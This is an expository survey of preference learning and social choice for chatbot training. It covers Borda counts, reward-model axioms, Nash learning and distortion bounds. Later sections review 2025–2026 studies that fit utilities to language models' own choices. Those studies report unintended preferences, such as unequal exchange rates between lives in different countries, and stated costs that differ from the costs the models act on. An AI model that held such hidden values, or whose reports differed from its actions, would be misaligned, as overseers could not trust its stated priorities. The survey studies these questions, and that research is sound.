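*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help students from poorer ones. If developers train the chatbot on everyone's comparisons, it will mention the grants less often. Most users will save a little time, but a few may lose their chance to afford college.

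Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons, however many there are. They also found that the pooled fit gets this ranking right if people's departures from the average utility are independent across options and have the same distribution for each option. This condition is plausible for ordinary differences in taste, but not for information that matters enormously to a minority.

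### What the pooled fit computes

The *Borda count* scores each option by how often people prefer it to another option, averaged over all the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that a pooled Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by their Borda counts if people compare every pair equally often and each option can have any utility. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for direct preference optimisation.

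The proof takes one step. At the best fit, the derivative of the loss with respect to each option's utility is zero, which means that the model's predicted wins for that option match its actual wins:

Σ 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(z))) = Σ P(A over z),

where both sums run over the other options z. Raising u(A) raises the left side, so an option with more wins needs a higher utility. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace this equation back to a 1929 paper on tournaments by Ernst Zermelo.

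Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A, all without noise.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Fitted utility | 1.24 | 1.55 | 0 |

The model predicts that people will choose B over A 58% of the time, but 60% prefer A. The result is defensible because B is everyone's first or second choice, while A is the last choice of 40%. Halpern and colleagues mention the usual complaint that Borda's rule favours bland options over distinctive ones.

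C's influence is harder to defend. If nobody had written C, A would have won by 60 to 40. Even a duplicate can change the winner. Suppose only 75% of people prefer B to C, so that A leads B by 0.60 to 0.575. If the chatbot then produces a paraphrase of C that people like exactly as much as C, B overtakes A by 0.633 to 0.60. Chatbots produce many paraphrases, so this is a real concern. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and co-authors that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others, though someone still has to decide what counts as a close resemblance.

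Borda's rule also rewards dishonesty. In the table, A's supporters could claim to prefer C to B, which would reduce B's score to 0.4 and make A the winner.

### Axioms that reward models fail

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests reward learning against two axioms from social choice theory, the study of voting and other group decisions. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires the learned reward to match the majority's ranking if the majority verdicts on all pairs form a ranking and some reward in the model's class produces it. *Pareto optimality* requires the learned reward to rank one answer above another if everyone prefers it.

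The fit in the table violates the first axiom, since the majority verdicts rank A first, B second and C third. This is not necessarily a fault, because in the college example the axiom would require the chatbot to leave out the grants.

Pareto optimality is much harder to give up. A Bradley-Terry fit satisfies it if each answer's utility can take any value, but reward models also have to score new answers, so they rely on features that answers share. Suppose a model scores answers by a weighted sum of humour and accuracy. Everyone gives accuracy a weight of 1, while 60% of people give humour a weight of 1 and 40% give it −2. Answer A scores 2 for humour and 1 for accuracy, B scores 1 for each, and C scores 0 for each. The majority therefore ranks them A, B, C, and the minority ranks them C, B, A.

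Answer A is funnier than answer B but no more accurate, and 60% of people prefer A. B is both funnier and more accurate than answer C, and 60% prefer B. Accuracy seems to make no difference, so the best fit gives humour a weight of 0.27 and accuracy a weight of 0. The model therefore ranks an inaccurate answer with a humour score of 0.5 above an accurate answer with a humour score of 0, although everyone prefers the accurate one.

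Nobody had compared those last two answers. Ge and colleagues proved that the failure can occur even if the model is fitted to everyone's complete ranking of all the answers, and that it affects a broad family of loss functions, not only Bradley-Terry's. They also designed a rule for such models that satisfies both axioms. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes an algorithm that violates the axioms less often than a Bradley-Terry model with the same features. Complete unanimity is rare in practice, so these results matter mainly because they show that a reward model can fail to reflect even the clearest agreement.

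### Majority cycles and equilibrium policies

Sometimes majority preferences don't form a ranking, even though each person's do. Suppose 30% of people rank three answers A, B, C, another 30% rank them B, C, A, another 30% rank them C, A, B, and the last 10% rank them C, B, A. Then 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A, which is a cycle.

A pooled Bradley-Terry fit ranks C first because C beats A by a wide margin, even though most people prefer B to C. In 2023 Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed *Nash learning from human feedback*, which does without a single utility. Two policies compete to produce the answer that people prefer, and the developer looks for an equilibrium, a policy that no rival can beat more than half the time. Voting theorists call the same rule *maximal lotteries*.

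In the example, the equilibrium policy gives answer B half the time and A and C a quarter of the time each. A rival that always answers C wins 70% of the time against A, 40% against B and, counting a tie as half a win, 50% against C. Weighted by how often the policy gives each answer, its overall win rate is 50%. Rivals that always answer A or always answer B also win half the time.

Developers approximate the equilibrium by training a chatbot against versions of itself, usually with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Without the penalty, if one answer beats every other by majority vote, the equilibrium policy always gives that answer, even if the majority is only 51%.

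### How much average utility the methods can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare these methods by their *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the trained policy. They make utilities comparable between people by assuming that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone answers by a logit rule with the same β.

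Some loss is unavoidable if each person makes only one comparison. Suppose β is 5. A fifth of people value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0. The rest value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. People then split almost exactly evenly on every pair, so the comparisons don't reveal which answer has the highest average utility. A's average is 0.20, and each other answer's is 0.08. With many answers to choose from, any method will usually miss A and get 2.5 times less average utility than it could have.

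In general, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β).

Nash learning achieves exactly this. Gölz and colleagues proved an upper bound equal to the square of this number for two-stage training and direct preference optimisation. The table applies when nothing limits how far the chatbot may move from the reference model.

| β | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper bound for the other two methods |
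|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

When people choose noisily, the probability of a choice rises almost in proportion to the utility gap, so little information about preference strength is lost. More is lost when raters are more consistent, because moderate and strong preferences then produce similar choice probabilities.

Nash learning keeps its guarantee when the chatbot can move only a limited distance from the reference model, but the distortion of the other two methods can then grow exponentially with β. A version of Gölz and colleagues' example shows why. Suppose β is 10, and 999 people in 1,000 value C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, while the remaining person values B at 1 and the others at 0. Against C, A wins 0.06% of the time and B wins 0.10%, with B's wins coming almost entirely from that one person. If nearly all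 comparisons involve C, the reward model ranks B above A. If the reference model also almost never produces C, the limit in effect leaves the chatbot to choose between A and B, and it chooses B, whose average utility is a hundredth of A's.

This requires most of the answers people compared to be ones the reference model rarely gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can be when the compared answers come from the reference model itself. All these figures are worst cases, so they do not show how much utility real chatbots lose.

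### Finding out who disagrees

Developers can have goals other than maximizing average utility. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but a developer who dislikes inequality would choose the first. To make that choice, she needs to know how utilities vary between people.

If each person compares only one pair, the pooled comparisons cannot show whether people disagree or are indifferent. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) give a short proof in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. Suppose half the raters have utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, and the other half have 0, 1 and 2. Their pooled choices split exactly evenly on every pair, as they would if everyone were indifferent between all three. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026)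 adds that choices can also be ambiguous because some people had no preference but had to pick an option.

Asking raters to pick the best of three options separates the first two cases. Indifferent raters choose each option a third of the time, while divided raters choose B 24% of the time and A and C 38% each. Chidambaram and colleagues use a 2012 theorem by Fox and co-authors to show that one such choice per person can reveal the whole distribution of rater types. The theorem requires that utilities be weighted sums of known features and that the options be varied enough. Complete rankings of three or more options also work. Two comparisons from the same person can also work if the developer records who made them. Among the divided raters, 30% choose both A over B and B over C, compared with 25% of the indifferent ones.

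Without such data, a developer has to add assumptions. Siththaranjan and colleagues assumed that the utilities of the two answers in a pair vary independently, and trained reward models that estimate a range of utilities for each answer. Their data mixed comparisons of which answer was more helpful with comparisons of which was less harmful. They tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher on 25% of these prompts. One of the new models did so on 32% when the researchers used the average of each answer's range, and on 13% when they used a value near the bottom. With the lower value, its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

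### The case for keeping utilities

Majority cycles are evidence against a single utility for the group, but not against utilities for its members. An equilibrium policy also depends only on how often answers win. In the example with utility gaps of 2 and 50, it always gives A, as would a policy that maximizes a pooled utility, although B is far better on average. Win rates alone do not measure how much better one answer is than another, which a developer needs to know when a better answer carries a risk or takes longer to produce.

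Chidambaram and colleagues still use utilities, but fit a separate one for each type of rater. Their method alternates between estimating each rater's type and training a chatbot for each type. It then trains one final chatbot to minimise the largest loss that any type suffers. Comparing those losses again requires a common unit for different people, and the method uses the scale of the fitted rewards. Types whose members answer more consistently have larger fitted rewards, so their losses appear larger and the final chatbot favours them. A developer who has measured each type's consistency can correct for this, but would still have to decide, like Harsanyi's group, how much each type's utility should count.

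## Utilities fitted to language models' own choices since 2025

Raters' comparisons shape a chatbot's answers, but the chatbot may also have preferences that nobody meant to give it. Since 2025, researchers have looked for such preferences by fitting utilities to language models' own choices. Researchers can ask a model thousands of questions and then give it a task, to check whether a utility fitted to its answers also predicts its actions. This is much harder to do with people.

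### Choices between 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compiled 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models two descriptions at a time and asked which state of the world each model would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". Each pair appeared in both orders so that a habit of picking the first option would cancel out.

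They fitted Thurstone's model to the answers, giving each outcome its own mean and amount of noise and assuming no correlation between outcomes. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger models. Preference cycles were also rarer in models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For the largest models, cycles appeared in less than 1% of sampled triples, compared with the 25% expected from random answers.

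The cycle rate also depends on how far apart the outcomes are in utility. If our chooser with utilities of 2, 1 and 0 compares each pair once, her three answers form a cycle 13% of the time. With utilities of 10, 5 and 0 and the same noise, they do so about once in 11,000 times. The list includes both parrots and property rights, so the outcomes in many triples are probably far apart.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the models value gambles by their expected utility. They estimated the utility of a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, from the model's choices between the gamble and other outcomes, then compared it with the average utility of the prizes. The gap was smaller in more capable models. This was also true when the model had to judge the probabilities itself, as when they compared the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election with the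 utilities of wins by individual candidates. Thurstone's model does not guarantee this result, since utilities estimated from noisy choices need not match those estimated from gambles.

Another test used 20 small Markov processes, each with two starting states that lead to a good or a bad end state with different probabilities. In more capable models, the utilities of the starting states were closer to the expected value of some reward assigned to the end states. This pattern no longer held when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, which suggests that the utilities depended on the models' world knowledge as well as the stated probabilities.

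The best-known results are exchange rates between lives. GPT-4o, for example, appeared to value one life in Japan as much as roughly ten in the United States. Mazeika and colleagues calculated such rates by fitting the utility of N lives in a country with the curve a ln N + b. If a is the same for two countries, a rate of ten to one means their values of b differ by 2.3a. When a is small, ten lives have barely more utility than one, so even a slight preference between countries produces a large exchange rate. The rate alone therefore doesn't show how strongly the model favours one country.

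### Better versions of the same outcome

If someone prefers A to B, she should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used this idea to test the claim that language models have coherent values. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had a language model write three worse and three better versions of each by changing one relevant property. Each outcome and its six variants formed a seven-step ladder. They kept 100 ladders after checks that included asking another model, GPT-5.5, to put the steps in order.

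Each model then chose between each step and each of 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair. This gave 3,000 curves for each model, showing how often it chose the ladder's outcome as that outcome improved. A curve passed if it never fell. Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of curves passed. The pass rate ranged from 10.1% for a model without chatbot training to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning.

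When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97% of the time. Yet a model might prefer step 5 to step 4 but choose step 4 more often than step 5 when each was compared with the same outside statement. Cycles can still be very rare among randomly chosen outcomes, because neighbouring steps are close together.

Larger models did not do consistently better, but letting a model reason before answering helped all three sizes of GPT-5.4.

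| Model | Curves that passed without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict in that a single small dip fails the whole curve. If each of the six steps up a ladder independently had a 92% chance of going the right way or staying level, only about 60% of curves would pass. The best-fitting rising or falling curve explained 93% of the variation on average, and a model's position on the ladder helped predict held-out choices. These results are more consistent with a noisy utility than with no utility.

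The test is also lenient, since a model that ignored the ladder and always chose the same option would pass every time. Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, but its average curves were flat, and only 58% of its curves with reasoning showed a statistically significant rise. GPT-5.4 nano without reasoning passed far less often, yet 86% of its curves showed such a rise. The pass rate is therefore not a pure measure of how well preferences follow the improvements.

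### Preferred outcomes as incentives

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first fitted Thurstone utilities to seven models' choices about policies and about saving people of various nationalities and religions, or animals of various species. The utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 0.944.

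The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese texts into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three language models, which did not see the outcomes, judged which of the two texts was better.

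In 8,400 such pairs, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, leaving out ties. Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts of the prompt to check that their method could detect a difference in quality.

| Texts compared | Wins for the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Urged to make an effort against not urged | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
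| Called "world-class" against called "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The models wrote better when urged to, so they had not already been doing their best. Larger differences in utility did not lead to larger differences in quality, and letting the models reason made no difference on the essay task. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent answers to forced choices are not evidence of desires that motivate behaviour. They did not test the most capable models because of the cost.

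### Advice, refusals and diagnoses

Earlier experiments at the UK AI Security Institute found that preferences predict some kinds of behaviour but not others. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five models to compare 72 potential donation recipients. Each model's ranking closely matched its advice to users about where to donate, with rank correlations from 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often when the advice involved recipients they ranked low.

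The match with advice is not very surprising, since asking which recipient a user should support is much like asking which one the model prefers. The refusals are a different kind of behaviour, but they may share a cause with the rankings rather than depend on them. For example, if training made a model cautious about controversial organisations, it might both rank them low and avoid discussing them.

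Slama and colleagues also gave the models a reading test in which correct answers would supposedly earn money for a recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, with effects of less than one percentage point, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear relationship. On more complex tasks, where the model could use software tools, the researchers found no effect, but they had too few trials to detect a small one.

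In medical decisions, a model's stated priorities can differ from those that fit its choices. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient was ill and, separately, whether to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. They used a logit model to estimate the relative weight each model's choices gave to avoiding a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral.

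Yamin and colleagues report that costs inferred from models' decisions describe the models' actions substantially better than the costs the models state. All the models they tested struggled to describe the costs that best explained their decisions and to adopt different costs on request.

These estimates depend on the model's beliefs, as Savage's do. Leaving deferral aside, suppose a model starts to diagnose an illness once it reports a probability of 20%. It then appears to treat a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm. But if it reports 20% when the probability it acts on is one third, the correct ratio is two. Yamin and colleagues tried other ways of asking for probabilities and found no significant change in their results.

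### When answers and actions disagree

Methods that combine comparisons with demonstrations assume that the same reward function explains both. Suppose a model says it prefers A to B in 731 of 1,000 questions, but works towards each equally often in 100 tasks. With a logit link, a fit to the answers alone makes A's utility 1 higher than B's, while a fit to the actions alone gives no difference. A single utility fitted to all 1,100 observations puts the difference at 0.90 and predicts that the model will work towards A 71% of the time. Because answers are easier to collect than actions, they can dominate the fit, which then matches the answers well but predicts the actions poorly.

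An observer could keep the single utility function by assuming that β is zero for the actions, but the utility would then have no influence on what the model does. If the actions instead consistently favoured B, no positive β could reconcile them with the answers, and the observer would need two utility functions. Zhou and Ackerman's result could be a case of very low β. However, a model that states one ratio of costs and acts on another needs two functions, provided its reported beliefs are right.

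The evidence is mixed on whether models have a stable utility or only react to particular wordings. The failed ladders suggest that they only react to wording, and so do experiments on shopping. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), models chose the premium option more than three times as often when a purchase was called a special treat instead of a normal one. That could be sensible, since a treat serves a different purpose. Paying with a gift card instead of from a checking account also raised the rate by 36%, which is harder to justify. But people's choices depend on such cues too, and a fitted utility predicted 94% of held-out choices, which it could not do if models' reactions were purely arbitrary.

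Alternatively, the utility may be real but specific to the question format. A model trained on a great deal of text about which outcomes people consider good can rank them consistently without any tendency to bring them about. This would explain why the rankings predict advice so well and effort so poorly. Mazeika and colleagues did find that the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time when asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. But these questions also asked what the model would choose, so the answers do not show that the utility governs its actions.

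The behavioural tests may also be too weak. Suppose extra effort raises the chance of winning by ten percentage points, and the model values two prizes at 2 and 1 more than no prize. Extra effort then gains 0.2 for one prize and 0.1 for the other, so the model should work harder for just the preferred prize if the disutility of the effort is between 0.1 and 0.2. If it is lower, the model should work harder for both, and if it is higher, for neither. Forced choices between outcomes don't measure this disutility or how each outcome compares with getting nothing.

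This objection does not fully explain Zhou and Ackerman's result. The models wrote better when urged to, so effort must have some downside for them. For that downside to explain the result, it would have to outweigh every prize, including saving 1,000 lives. The models may have doubted that the sponsor existed, although harmful outcomes described in the same way did affect their writing.

Games provide a different test because a player's actions directly affect the payoffs. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had models play three games in which private gain conflicts with the common good, such as sharing a limited resource. They estimated how much weight each model gave to its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. They also estimated how far ahead each model planned,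 how consistently it chose and how often it repeated its last action, to avoid mistaking poor planning for selfishness.

Preferences estimated from 15 standard tests in behavioural economics did not consistently predict how language models played games. But models of behaviour fitted to one game retained some predictive power in the others. This suggests that language models have some stable priorities, which the standard tests partly miss. However, the fitted models also include habits such as repeating the last action, so part of their predictive power may come from those habits rather than from preferences.
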